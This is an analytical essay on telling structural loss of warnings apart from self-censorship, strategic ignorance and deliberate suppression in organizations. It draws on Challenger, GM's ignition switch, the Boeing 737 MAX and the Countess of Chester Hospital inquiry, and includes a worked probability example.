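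McDonald was sitting at the back of the room. He recalled in 2016 that he thought Mulloy's statement was true but "about as deceiving as anything I ever heard". He told the commission that Thiokol had recommended in writing not to launch below 53°F. The commission might well have learned this eventually, but the managers had not told it. Thiokol ordered its engineers not to discuss the matter publicly, and Ebeling and Boisjoly spoke to NPR anonymously because they feared for their jobs. The company also demoted McDonald, then relented when members of Congress threatened its future NASA contracts.

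Lovingood knew about the original advice when he left it out of his testimony, since he had understood it on the first call and urged Reinartz to act on it. His testimony is therefore some evidence of concealment after the accident. It is much weaker evidence about why NASA launched, because a manager who had believed the boosters were safe would have had just as strong a reason not to mention the warning after the crew died.

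The early testimony makes these managers less reliable about their own motives, and much of the evidence for Marshall's good faith that night comes from what they said later. McDonald and Boisjoly had an interest too, because their account blamed others. Lund's testimony deserves more weight than most because it made him look bad. He admitted that he had let Marshall reverse the burden of proof and had not noticed.

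## How can structural loss be told apart from suppression?

When Mulloy called Aldrich on the night before the Challenger launch, he did not mention the O-rings. That omission is consistent with both an honest mistake and concealment. Inquiries into lost knowledge often face this ambiguity, and they make it harder to resolve if they consider only structural loss and a cover-up, because there are at least two possibilities in between.

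### Four explanations for one missing fact

Suppose a technician at a water company tests the tap water at a school and finds too much lead. She repeats the test, gets a normal result and enters only the second result, because the form has room for one number. Her manager could look up both results but doesn't, and the company tells the school the water is safe.

If the technician thought she had contaminated the first sample and the form had no place to mention it, the omission was structural secrecy, because nobody meant to hide anything.

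If she suspected that the first result was right but didn't want to look like a troublemaker, it was self-censorship. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argue that powerful forces in many organizations lead employees to withhold information about problems on a wide scale. Their shorter article *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. Of the working MBA students they interviewed, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. This can happen without anyone making a threat. If someone disagrees with the boss and then misses a promotion for another reason, colleagues may decide that the disagreement was the cause and spread the story.

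Strategic ignorance means arranging not to learn something so that you can carry on, or deny knowing later. The manager was practicing it if he chose not to look at the first results because a high one would oblige him to shut off the school's taps. The law has a related idea, willful blindness. The sociologist Linsey McGoey uses "strategic ignorance" more broadly. In an interview with New Humanist, she defines it as "the ability to exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power, which would include unknowns that nobody arranged. In *The logic of strategic ignorance*, McGoey (2012) studied how the US Food and Drug Administration licensed Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure, and suggests that doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete over who can claim to have known least about a drug's safety.

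Katz (1979), in *Concerted ignorance*, argues that people at work negotiate how much they will know about one another's performance. One of his examples is a firing that the organization presents as a resignation, which spares everyone from asking what went wrong.

Finally, if the manager saw the high result and told the technician to keep testing until she got a lower one, he was suppressing it, because he knowingly kept information from people entitled to it. Costas and Grey, in *Secrecy at Work*, follow Bok in saying that secrecy must be intentional. It doesn't require a plan, but forgetting to mention something doesn't count. They also don't regard secrecy as wrong in itself. A hospital that refuses to show patients' records to curious visitors is keeping secrets, but it isn't suppressing anything in the sense used here, because the visitors have no right to see them.

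In all four versions, the file holds the same form with one normal result. The truth may also be less clear-cut than any of them. Perhaps the technician half suspects that the first result was right and is relieved to have nowhere to write it, while her manager vaguely remembers that repeat tests caused trouble last year. It's hard to say whether either is hiding something, and they may not know themselves.

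Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, argue that willful ignorance comes in degrees and can change as a situation develops. Essén and Alvesson (2026), in *Juggling Ambiguity in Sustained Ignoring Work*, followed such changes at Karolinska, a Swedish medical university and its hospital. In 2010 Karolinska recruited the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini, who became famous for replacing patients' windpipes with plastic tubes. Over the next five years, a growing group of critics warned of possible scientific and clinical malpractice. Their warnings reached managers at five levels, but Karolinska kept supporting him until the media reported the problems in 2016. It fired him that year.

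The managers did look into some of the warnings. Essén and Alvesson report that the managers treated it as clear who was competent and who was responsible, but as very unclear what was true and what would happen if they acted. The warnings reached the managers, so a loss on the way up can't explain why they did so little. But the researchers picked the case because it was extreme, and they began their interviews assuming that ignoring the warnings had taken work. The study is therefore good evidence about how people can keep ignoring something, but weaker evidence that these managers were doing that rather than just being slow to understand.

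One failure may also involve several people with different motives. *Organised ignorance* (Knudsen, Pors and Bakken, 2023) introduces a collection of studies of ignorance that can arise without any one person intending it. In one study, Plesner and Justesen found that nearly everyone involved in a digitalization project helped to deny that it was failing, though they had different reasons and did not always agree.

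The collapse of Barings, a British merchant bank, had a similar mixture of causes. The bank failed in 1995 after its trader Nick Leeson lost about $1 billion in Singapore. Leeson hid his losses, which was suppression, but he could do this partly because he ran both the trading and the office that processed the trades. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) reports that an internal audit had recommended separating the two jobs in mid-1994, and that several top executives saw the report, but nobody had acted on it by the time the bank failed. Investigators are more likely to learn whether structure or suppression was to blame if they ask about each person who could have passed the information on, rather than about Barings as a whole.

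### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what they predict about the missing information and about what happens when someone goes looking for it.

| Question | Structural loss | Self-censorship | Strategic ignorance | Deliberate suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did good news get lost as often as bad? | Often | No | No | No |
| Did someone keep and circulate a record? | Usually | Perhaps a private one | Nobody made one, or the person in charge avoided it | No, or only an altered one |
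| Did people answer truthfully when asked directly? | Yes | If they felt safe | Yes, but they knew little | No |
| Did a new channel fix the problem? | Yes, if it suited the information | Only if people trusted it | No, because the person in charge still avoided the facts | Not while the same people controlled it |
| Who gained? | Nobody in particular | The person who kept quiet | The person who could deny knowing | The person who withheld it |

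If only bad news disappears, that suggests a motive but doesn't prove one, because a reporting procedure can have the same effect. A procedure can also filter out good news, as NASA's delta reviews mostly did by covering only the unexpected. An investigator would need to compare what people at the bottom knew, good and bad, with what reached the top, and then check whether the procedure favored one kind. Even a clear bias against bad news wouldn't show whether a technician was afraid to report it or a manager hid it.

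A circulated record is stronger evidence of innocence, since people who want to hide a fact don't usually circulate it. But the record must be the original. After the deadly crush at England's Hillsborough football stadium in 1989, junior police officers wrote their witness statements freely on blank paper. According to *Concerted Collusion* (2022), senior officers then set up a group of mid-ranking officers to alter the statements. The group removed evidence that reflected badly on the police and added material that damaged the victims' reputations. Anyone who checked only whether the police had kept official statements would have missed the cover-up.

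A public record can also have little effect. In 2000 a medical journal published a trial by the drug company Merck in which heart attacks and strokes were four times as common among patients on its painkiller Vioxx as among those on a competing drug. Choo writes that Merck attributed the difference to a protective effect of the other drug and did not withdraw Vioxx until 2004. Choo calls this "risk denial", because the company had the warning on record but discounted it. Merck may have believed its own explanation, but ignorance of the risk can't explain the delay.

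People who left something out innocently will usually mention it when asked a specific question, such as "Did any sample from that school come out high?" If the question is only "Do you have any concerns?", the technician can keep quiet without lying. Morrison and Milliken warn that employees may filter out bad news even when managers ask for feedback, so a vague answer may come from fear rather than a plan to deceive.

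A truthful "I didn't know" also doesn't show why the person didn't know. When the scandal over phone hacking by British journalists broke in 2011, Rupert Murdoch, who ran the company that employed them, said he had known nothing about the crimes. The head of any large company could say this honestly after a scandal, and it would still be unclear whether the facts hadn't reached them because of the company's size or they had preferred not to ask.

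Opening a new channel comes closer to an experiment. If the water company adds a second box to its form and high results start to appear, the old form was probably the problem. Morrison and Milliken recommend channels that let people speak anonymously, which suggests a way to separate fear from structure: a company could open a named channel and an anonymous one at the same time. The missing facts should arrive through both if people had merely lacked a way to report problems, but mostly through the anonymous one if they had been afraid.

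However, a new channel can fail for several reasons. Employees who distrust their managers may be cynical when those managers suddenly want to hear from them. Some designs fail even though everyone means well. In another study that Knudsen and colleagues introduce, Højlund and Simonsen describe a psychiatric hospital whose glass walls were meant to make it open but led patients and staff to restrict what they did and what they looked at. Patients could see the staff talking behind the glass but couldn't hear them. At Karolinska, another channel would probably have achieved little, since the critics had already reached five levels of managers.

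Someone acting on knowledge they claim not to have is stronger evidence of suppression than someone gaining from the loss. A manager who believes that the school's water is safe has no reason to start sending his own daughter there with bottled water. Almost everyone gains for a while when bad news disappears, including people who never knew about it. The water company saves money and the school stays open whether or not the technician meant to hide anything.

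### An example in odds

Suppose investigators find that the water company lost only bad news, but that someone had kept a record of the high results and circulated it. The first finding points toward suppression and the second away from it. To combine them, the investigators need to estimate how likely each finding would be under suppression and under structural loss. The numbers in this example are invented.

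| Finding | Chance under suppression | Chance under structural loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only bad news was lost | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A circulated record exists | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Assume that the investigators start with even odds, and that the two signs are independent, so that within each explanation, one sign doesn't make the other more or less likely. The odds of suppression against structural loss are then

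1 × (0.8 / 0.4) × (0.2 / 0.7) = 4/7

which is a probability of 4/11, or about 36%.

In a hypothetical group of 200 companies that lost a warning, 100 suppressed it and 100 lost it structurally. Of the 100 that suppressed it, 80 lost only bad news, and 16 of those had a circulated record. Of the 100 that lost it structurally, 40 lost only bad news, and 28 of those had a circulated record. So 44 companies lost only bad news and had a circulated record, and 16 of them suppressed the warning.

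If the investigators had looked for a record and found none, the same calculation would give 64 companies that suppressed the warning and 12 that didn't, so the probability of suppression would be about 84%. Because the result depends so much on the record, it would be worth checking that nobody had altered it.

The probability of suppression also depends on the independence assumption. A company whose structure loses mainly bad news may also be poor at circulating records. If only 40% of such companies had a circulated record, instead of 70%, there would be 16 companies of each kind and the probability of suppression would be 50%.

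The starting odds are also debatable. Vaughan cites Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct by public organizations, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Starting odds of 2 to 15 would lower the probability of suppression to about 7%. But those figures don't fit the question well, because someone can hide a fact on impulse, and the review included only cases of misconduct.

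More seriously, the calculation leaves out explanations between structural loss and suppression, such as self-censorship. Suppose all three explanations start out equally likely, and self-censorship has a 0.9 chance of losing only bad news and a 0.3 chance of leaving a circulated record. The probability of suppression then falls to about 23%, with structural loss at 39% and self-censorship at 38%. An investigator who considered only the original two explanations would miss self-censorship, even though it is almost as likely as structural loss.

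### Can structural secrecy explain any failure?

The most serious objection to the theory seems to be that nearly any failure can be blamed on structure afterward. If a warning never reached the top, an investigator can blame the hierarchy. If it arrived and nobody understood it, the investigator can blame specialized language or too much paperwork. If managers understood it and refused to act, the investigator can blame the distribution of power, which Vaughan also counts as part of the structure. She attributes the concealment at NASA to conditions that all organizations share, so an investigator will find them wherever there has been a failure.

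Choo uses the refusal to photograph Columbia's wing in orbit as his example of "structural impediment", in which people recognize a warning but rules and roles prevent an effective response. He gives three reasons for the refusal: the requests had not gone through the proper channels, managers didn't see a need for the pictures, and they were worried about delay. He puts all three under the same label, though only the first is clearly about structure. The second is a judgment about the danger, and the third is about the schedule.

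Hindsight makes the label easier to apply. Safeguard's *When concerns are blocked* reports that inquiries into major accidents find the knowledge needed to prevent them "existed somewhere in the system". That may well be true, but it would be more informative if someone had also checked organizations that had no accident. Barry Turner, for example, based his theory on 84 official reports, all on accidents. If investigators found an unheeded worry in 90% of organizations after a disaster, but would also find one in 90% of organizations where nothing went wrong, the finding would be no evidence about what caused the disasters.

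A structural explanation fails for anyone shown to have understood the danger beforehand. The best evidence would date from before the accident, such as a letter or a diary, because people's memories and motives change afterward. The explanation is also doubtful if information keeps stopping at one person. Suppose the water company's ten district managers all use the same forms, have similar staff and report to the same office. If high lead readings reach headquarters from nine districts but not from the tenth, the structure they share can't explain the difference.

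To test the theory in general, researchers would have to make predictions before they knew the outcome. They could record how many levels and sites each of 50 companies had, and whether its reviewers could run their own tests. With the owners' permission, they could then plant a harmless but serious-looking fault in each company's equipment and see whether the director heard about it. The theory predicts that the news would get lost more often in companies with more levels and more reviewers who couldn't run their own tests. If these factors made no difference, either the theory is wrong or structure matters much less than Vaughan thinks. Her comparison of NASA with air traffic control was a step in this direction, but she already knew that NASA had lost spacecraft.

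### Structure as a way of hiding things

Structural loss and suppression overlap when someone designs or keeps a structure because it hides things. Alvesson and colleagues describe research by Carol Heimer on HIV clinics that used ignorance to protect their interests. The clinics withheld some knowledge from outsiders altogether and split other knowledge into separate areas so that outsiders couldn't get the full picture. Splitting knowledge this way has much the same effect as an ordinary division of labor, but it is deliberate.

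A group can even do this to itself. Elise Lobedez, who contributed to the collection on organized ignorance, studied activists in France's yellow vest protests who shared the motto "You can't report to the police or leak information you don't know". If questioned, an activist who had followed this rule could truthfully tell the police that they didn't know.

The activists were practicing compartmentalization, which means deliberately limiting what each part of a system learns. This can be legitimate, as when a hospital lets its billing office see what treatment a patient had but not what the patient told a psychiatrist. Compartmentalization becomes suppression when it keeps information from someone entitled to it, such as a regulator or the hospital's own safety director.

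A structure designed for concealment would look like structural loss on most of the tests. Employees would answer every question honestly because they would have nothing to hide. They might keep accurate records and circulate them, as long as no one outside the inner circle received all the pieces. A circulated record made suppression less likely in the odds example, but it would be misleading here. As Meiksins argued about Challenger, compliance with the rules doesn't rule out that someone used them as cover.

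Investigators would have to look instead at the history of the arrangement, including who proposed it, what alternatives those people rejected, and what they did when someone pointed out the gap. That history may be vague on purpose, because someone who designs a reporting system to hide things is unlikely to write down the reason. Simon, in *Wrongs of Ignorance and Ambiguity*, finds deliberate ignorance and calculated ambiguity in scandals from Watergate to Enron, and says lawyers are especially likely to limit their responsibility by avoiding both knowledge and clear statements.

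More often, perhaps, someone notices that an existing structure hides things and leaves it alone. Katz's earlier article, *Cover-up and collective integrity* (1977), examines how an organization's members can drift from accepted practices into illegitimate cover-ups. The water company's form, for example, may have had one box for 30 years because nobody thought to add another. Then an auditor tells the manager that the form hides high readings. If he keeps it because a new one would be expensive, he may be negligent, but he isn't concealing anything. If he keeps it because he would rather not know the readings, that is strategic ignorance. If he already knows that some are high and keeps the form so that the schools won't find out, that is suppression. The technician fills in the same box in every case, so she sees no difference.

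Katz's 1979 article suggests that staff turnover and a dual organizational system could make strategic ignorance less likely. Turnover might help because a newcomer has not yet agreed with anyone about what to ignore. A new manager at the water company might ask why the form has only one box, although he could also learn to stop asking.

Barings executives knew from the 1994 audit that Leeson controlled both trading and settlement, but they left him in charge of both. They probably weren't trying to hide his losses, since those losses destroyed their bank. Choo attributes their decision to seeing Leeson as a star and valuing quick decisions over controls.

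## What do later inquiries show?

The two official inquiries into Challenger had much the same evidence but disagreed about how far poor communication was to blame. Similar disputes have followed many disasters since. Three of the best documented concern General Motors' faulty ignition switch, the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and the deaths of babies at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England. The questions in each case are what people knew, where they stopped passing it on, and whether anyone hid it. It also helps to know who ordered each investigation, because some answers were more convenient for whoever ordered it.

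### General Motors' ignition switch

In 2002 an engineer at General Motors (GM) approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn it from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. This stopped the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM put the switch in small cars such as the Chevrolet Cobalt and did not start recalling them until February 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

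GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor who chaired the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long. Much of what he described in his 2014 report to GM's board is structural secrecy, though he didn't call it that. Engineers noticed the stalling before the Cobalt went on sale, customers complained about it, and newspaper reviewers wrote about it in 2005. But the engineers thought a driver could still steer and brake a stalled car, so they classified the problem as one of "customer convenience". This classification made it legitimate to weigh the cost of a repair, and in 2005 they closed an internal inquiry because no solution had an "acceptable business case".

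They had missed the connection to the airbags. Other people at GM had designed the airbags to switch off when the key was in the accessory position, which makes sense for a parked car. As with the leaking pipe in the chemical plant example, neither group saw that the combination was dangerous.

In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper did link the switch to the airbags, in a report on a crash that had killed two teenagers. GM had a copy in its files for years, but its investigators did not use it. According to a 2014 staff report from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, also had the trooper's report and overlooked it. This is good evidence that people could miss the connection honestly, since the regulator had no stake in protecting GM's switch.

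In 2006 the engineer who had approved GM's original switch approved a stronger one but kept the same part number. When GM's investigators later tried to work out why newer cars had fewer failures, their records showed the old and new switches as identical. An expert working for a dead driver's family found the difference in 2013 by comparing actual switches. The engineer said he did not remember approving the change. Whether he was hiding it or had only neglected the paperwork, the unchanged part number misled his colleagues in the same way.

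Valukas also found evidence of self-censorship. A GM employee left the word "stall" out of a bulletin he drafted for dealers about the switch. He called it a "hot" word because it might suggest that the cars needed a recall. He also said he was reluctant to press safety issues because his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. GM had also trained staff to avoid words such as "defect" in writing and to say instead that a part "does not perform to design".

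Valukas found no evidence that any employee had knowingly traded safety for cost, or that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had known about the switch before the final months. Barra summarized his findings as "a pattern of incompetence and neglect" and said he had found no conspiracy. She dismissed 15 employees. This explanation suited GM, which faced lawsuits and a criminal investigation and would have paid far more for deliberate concealment. Valukas's law firm, Jenner & Block, had also long worked for the company. But calling his report a whitewash would be unfair, because he named the people he blamed and published details that helped GM's opponents.

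In September 2015, federal prosecutors in New York charged GM with concealing the defect from the regulator and with wire fraud. In a settlement, GM admitted the underlying facts and paid $900 million, and the prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if it behaved well for three years. A carmaker must report a safety defect within five working days. According to the agreed statement of facts, some GM employees knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, but the company took about 20 months to tell the regulator. During that time, employees handled the matter outside the normal recall process, while GM gave the regulator presentations about how well that process worked.

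The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because their main explanations apply to different years. Before 2012, most of the people involved did not understand how serious the fault was. From then on, some of them did, and the regulator was entitled to be told. Valukas also covered the later delay, but treated it mainly as a slow search for the cause by people with no sense of urgency.

The settlement is weaker evidence of intent than GM's admission suggests, because a company may admit to a charge to avoid a riskier trial. Settling also lets prosecutors get a large penalty without having to prove what any one person was thinking, and in this case they did not charge any individual.

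### Boeing's 737 MAX

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled when its nose was high.

Boeing first designed the software to act only in unusual high-speed maneuvers, when it could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. Knowledge of this change spread unevenly, even inside the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that certified the plane. The table draws on 2020 reports by the Transportation Department's inspector general and the House Transportation Committee,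 and on the court record.

| Group | What they knew before the first crash | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers | That MCAS had become more powerful | How slowly an ordinary crew might react to a false activation |
| Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX | That MCAS existed | That it worked at low speeds, until November 2016 |
| FAA flight-test staff | That MCAS worked at low speeds | What the rest of the FAA had not been told |
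| FAA staff who set pilot training | That MCAS existed | That it worked at low speeds |
| Most airline pilots | Nothing about MCAS | That the software was on the plane |

Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, dealt with the FAA on training. In March 2016 he asked the agency's training staff to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. Eight months later he saw MCAS act at low speed in a simulator and messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

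If the message was sincere, structural loss may have come first and suppression second, with the same man involved in both. Boeing's engineers had changed the software without telling him, although his job was to describe it to the FAA. His word "unknowingly" is unusually good evidence that he hadn't been told, because he wrote it privately, two years before anyone died. Prosecutors alleged that he then deliberately withheld the information from the training staff. In January 2017 he reminded them to take MCAS out of their documents.

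The House committee went further and accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment". Some of its evidence is strong because it also dates from before the crashes. Minutes of a 2013 meeting show Boeing employees deciding to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and training. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic, but the company's safety analysis assumed crews would react within four. The committee found that Boeing did not share this result with the FAA. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator sessions.

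The minutes show a motive for describing the software in a particular way, but not that anyone thought it was dangerous. Someone who believes a system is safe may play it down to avoid extra training that seems like a waste of money. That can still be suppression, since the FAA was entitled to decide for itself whether the training was needed.

The committee looked beyond dishonest employees and criticized the arrangement under which Boeing's own staff did much of the FAA's certification work. This is an extreme form of information dependence, because Boeing paid the people who reviewed its work. Congress had encouraged this delegation, most recently in a law passed weeks before the first crash. Boeing's concealment was an easier subject for the committee's Democratic majority, which wrote the report, than Congress's own part in weakening oversight.

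In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. The agreed statement blamed two technical pilots for the deception, and the agreement described the misconduct as neither widespread nor assisted by senior management. In this case, an explanation based on concealment suited the company because it confined the wrongdoing to two people. A structural explanation suited Forkner, one of the two pilots, whose lawyers argued that the engineers had kept information from him and that he was a scapegoat. He was the only person to stand trial, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022 after less than two hours.

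The case against Boeing itself ended without a conviction. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that it had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the government made a new agreement and asked the judge to dismiss the charge, which he did that November while criticizing the outcome. Forkner's acquittal means that prosecutors had not proved his guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. It leaves open whether anyone at Boeing hid anything, and Boeing's settlement did not establish that Forkner did.

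The second crash needs a partly different explanation. After the first, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond if the nose kept dropping, and airlines learned that MCAS existed. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA did not share that estimate with the airlines, but its own officials knew of it. They let the planes keep flying because they judged that there was time for Boeing to fix the software.

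### The Countess of Chester Hospital

In 2015 and 2016 an unusual number of babies died or collapsed in the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital. The unit's senior doctors came to suspect a nurse, Lucy Letby. Juries later convicted her of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder others. The convictions are in dispute, and the Criminal Cases Review Commission is considering whether she should be allowed to appeal.

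We can judge how the hospital handled the doctors' suspicions without deciding whether the doctors were right. Senior managers asked for the public inquiry to be paused, but its chair, the appeal judge Kate Thirlwall, refused. HSJ's *Thirlwall*, a report in a health service trade journal, had a headline saying that safeguarding (protecting children and vulnerable adults from harm) had failed whether Letby was "guilty or not". The inquiry heard from more than 130 witnesses, according to Lowden (2026), in *Thirlwall Inquiry*, and published its report in September 2026.

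The concerns reached the hospital's executives. According to evidence at Letby's trial and the inquiry, the lead consultant sent them a review of the deaths in February 2016 and asked for an urgent meeting, which took place in May. After two more babies died in June, he asked a senior manager to take Letby off the unit, but the manager refused. The hospital moved Letby to office work in July and commissioned outside reviews, but it did not call the police until May 2017.

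But the people who received the warnings seem not to have understood what kind of warnings they were. Pilling, Barlow and Payne (2026) report in *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* that Thirlwall found a "complete failure" to protect the babies even though doctors had repeatedly raised concerns. Thirlwall wrote that nobody seemed to have understood that suspicion of a member of staff called for safeguarding action.

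One of her recommendations suggests that the misunderstanding went beyond Chester. England's National Health Service (NHS) has a procedure for sudden, unexpected deaths of children that brings in outside agencies such as the police. In the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45*, Thirlwall tells NHS England to inform every hospital trust with a neonatal unit immediately that the procedure also covers babies who have never left hospital. Hospital staff could easily think it was only for deaths at home.

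Structure explains much less of what the executives did once they had heard the doctors. Chris Ham, a health policy expert who has sat on several NHS boards, summarizes the inquiry's criticism in a blog post, *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* (2026). The inquiry criticized the chief executive, medical director and nursing director for obstructing a police investigation. It found that all three had been unwilling to take the consultants' concerns seriously and had acted to protect the hospital's reputation. It also accused the chief executive of "spin" and the medical director of trying to control the narrative. The police are investigating whether three former senior managers committed gross negligence manslaughter, and whether the hospital committed corporate manslaughter.

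These findings don't settle what the executives believed. If they thought the doctors were wrong, they may have believed they were protecting a nurse from a false accusation. But the police could have tested the suspicion, and delaying their investigation resembles NASA's refusal to photograph Columbia's wing. If the executives delayed it because they feared the result, that was strategic ignorance. If they also misled families or the board about what the doctors suspected, that would be suppression.

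The board's position was closer to the one Vaughan describes. Ham writes that the board accepted the executives' plans at an extraordinary meeting in July 2016, although it knew of the consultants' concerns and nobody was certain why the babies had died. Non-executive directors, the part-time members who are supposed to hold managers to account, typically work three or four days a month and depend on the executives for information. Most have no clinical training. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 37* notes that the non-executives at Chester included accountants and people with business experience, and that the hospital's annual reports strongly emphasized finance.

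However, one non-executive director challenged the plan, telling the nursing director that Letby might be a risk to patients even under supervision. He had run a local council and had no medical background to explain his doubts. The board depended on the executives for information, which made it hard to disagree with them, but his example suggests that a director could ask the right question with the information available. Ham calls the inquiry's failure to hold the board responsible a strange omission.

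### The warning about blame

Lowden reports that Thirlwall also criticized the NHS's "no blame" culture. The health service had sound reasons for moving away from blaming individuals. When hospitals punish honest mistakes, staff hide them, and a hospital that blames one tired nurse may leave in place the confusing labels that led to the error. But Bevan Brittan, a law firm that advises NHS employers, reads the report in *Has the NHS "Just Culture" Pendulum Swung Too Far?* (2026) as a warning that some organizations are so intent on finding system failures that they hesitate to hold anyone responsible. This matters for structural secrecy because investigators who expect to find a faulty system may stop looking once they have found one.

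Bevan Brittan distinguishes human error from risky behavior, reckless or intentional conduct, leadership failures and system weaknesses. It argues that as a general rule only human error should be free of personal sanctions. Sanctions seem reasonable for recklessness but strange for system weaknesses, because often no one person is responsible for such weaknesses.

In Taylor (2026), *Response to the publication of the Thirlwall Inquiry report*, Rosie Benneyworth, who leads the NHS's safety investigation body, said the inquiry had found that hospital staff feared disciplinary action for raising concerns. The two findings are compatible, because a hospital can be lenient toward managers who ignore a warning and still make life difficult for the person who gives it. Benneyworth draws a different lesson than Bevan Brittan does. She emphasizes investigations that look for systemic causes, which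 is also the kind of work her organization does.

Thirlwall's most interesting remedy is a one-page protocol for managers who hear that a colleague may have deliberately harmed a patient. Managers must act immediately on any concern raised in good faith. Whether they believe it is "irrelevant", and so is any uncertainty felt by the person who raised it. They may do nothing only if the concern is obviously irrational or malicious, and they must record that judgment.

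The protocol should help when a warning arrives but doesn't seem serious, because a manager no longer has to find it convincing before acting. It would also have left the Chester executives with fewer honest reasons to wait. But some innocent staff will have to leave their wards while someone investigates a mistaken suspicion. Another recommendation, for a set route for worrying data to reach senior managers, would probably have made less difference at Chester, where the doctors had already reached them.

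### Who wanted which explanation

Only a government minister can set up a public inquiry in Britain, and the minister also sets its terms and chooses its chair. Under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, the chair delivers the report to the minister. Ireton (2025), in *Reforming the UK Public Inquiry Process*, stresses that such inquiries are part of the political system and have an advisory role. The health secretary who commissioned the Thirlwall Inquiry also headed the Department of Health and Social Care, which is responsible for the NHS. The department took part in the inquiry and apologized to the families in its *Written Closing Submissions* (2025).

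| Investigation | Who was behind it | Main explanation | Whom it suited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valukas, 2014 | GM | Isolated departments and neglect | GM and its top executives |
| GM settlement, 2015 | Federal prosecutors and GM | Concealment from the regulator | Prosecutors, though GM avoided a trial |
| House committee, 2020 | The Democratic majority | Concealment by Boeing and weak oversight | Congress, in part |
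| Boeing settlement, 2021 | Federal prosecutors and Boeing | Deception by two technical pilots | Boeing's senior managers |
| Thirlwall, 2026 | The health secretary | Failures of local leadership and safeguarding | Ministers, in part |

Senior people in an accused organization most need an explanation that places the failure somewhere below them, and either structure or concealment can provide one. GM fits the expected pattern, in which the organization prefers a structural explanation and its critics prefer concealment. Boeing doesn't, because a company can also benefit from blaming a few dishonest employees.

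A sponsor's interest in an inquiry's findings doesn't make them wrong, but findings that went against that interest deserve extra weight. For example, a finding of innocent confusion would have helped Valukas's client, GM, but he reported evidence that pointed away from it, that a GM employee had avoided the word "stall." Thirlwall began her recommendations by criticizing the long-standing underfunding of hospital services for babies and children, which is the responsibility of the government that had appointed her.

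### Both explanations in one case

None of the three cases was purely structural or purely a cover-up. GM's engineers failed for years to connect the switch with the airbags, and after some employees had made the connection, the company failed to report it. At Boeing, the man who briefed the regulator did not hear about a software change, while other employees had planned from early on to make the software sound less new. At Chester, hospital staff did not recognize a safeguarding matter, and executives with a reputation to protect resisted the people raising it.

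At GM and Chester, and to some extent at Boeing, the trouble began when people put a problem in the wrong category. GM treated stalling as an inconvenience, Boeing treated MCAS as an addition to an old system, and Chester treated the doctors' suspicion as a dispute about a member of staff. The category determined which rules applied and who needed to be told, so a warning could fail to reach the right people even if nobody blocked it. The first choice of category looks mostly like a mistake at GM and Chester, but the 2013 minutes suggest that some people at Boeing chose the category for its effect.

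Other inquiries have also found both deliberate deception and failures to recognize danger. Seventy-two people died in the fire at Grenfell Tower in London in 2017. The inquiry found that three manufacturers had used "deliberate and sustained strategies" to mislead the market, according to Cedrec's *Final Grenfell report exposes decades of failures and corporate dishonesty*. It also blamed the architects, the builders and the council's building inspectors, who failed, among other things, to recognize that the cladding was dangerous. The deception was more effective because people who should have checked the manufacturers' claims did not.

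The inquiry into the killing of three girls in Southport in 2024 found that agencies repeatedly lost or diluted information about the killer and that none took responsibility for the risk he posed, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Southport Inquiry finds fundamental failure*. Newswav's *Muckamore abuse inquiry finds ‘profound and deeply troubling’ failures in care* reports that managers at Muckamore Abbey, a hospital near Belfast where staff abused patients, missed the pattern because they treated each complaint in isolation.

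In Britain's Post Office scandal, by contrast, some people knew the crucial fact. The Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over losses that existed only in its accounting software. In the Post Office Inquiry's *Introduction*, the chair wrote that he was satisfied a number of employees of the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, had known the software could show false losses. His finding does not establish that everyone who relied on the software knew this.

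### Inquiries study only disasters

Structural loss and concealment may appear together in these cases only because almost all of the inquiries were prompted by deaths. Organizations have several defenses against a dangerous fault, such as managers and regulators. A disaster is more likely when more than one of them fails, so the failures that inquiries study will tend to have more than one cause.

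Suppose 10,000 companies each have a dangerous fault. In 1,000 of them, the warning gets lost before it reaches the managers who could fix it. In 500, someone hides the fault from the regulator. If the two problems are unrelated, 50 companies will have both. Suppose also that either the managers or the regulator would prevent a disaster if they knew about the fault. Then only those 50 companies have a disaster, and every inquiry into a disaster finds both structural loss and concealment.

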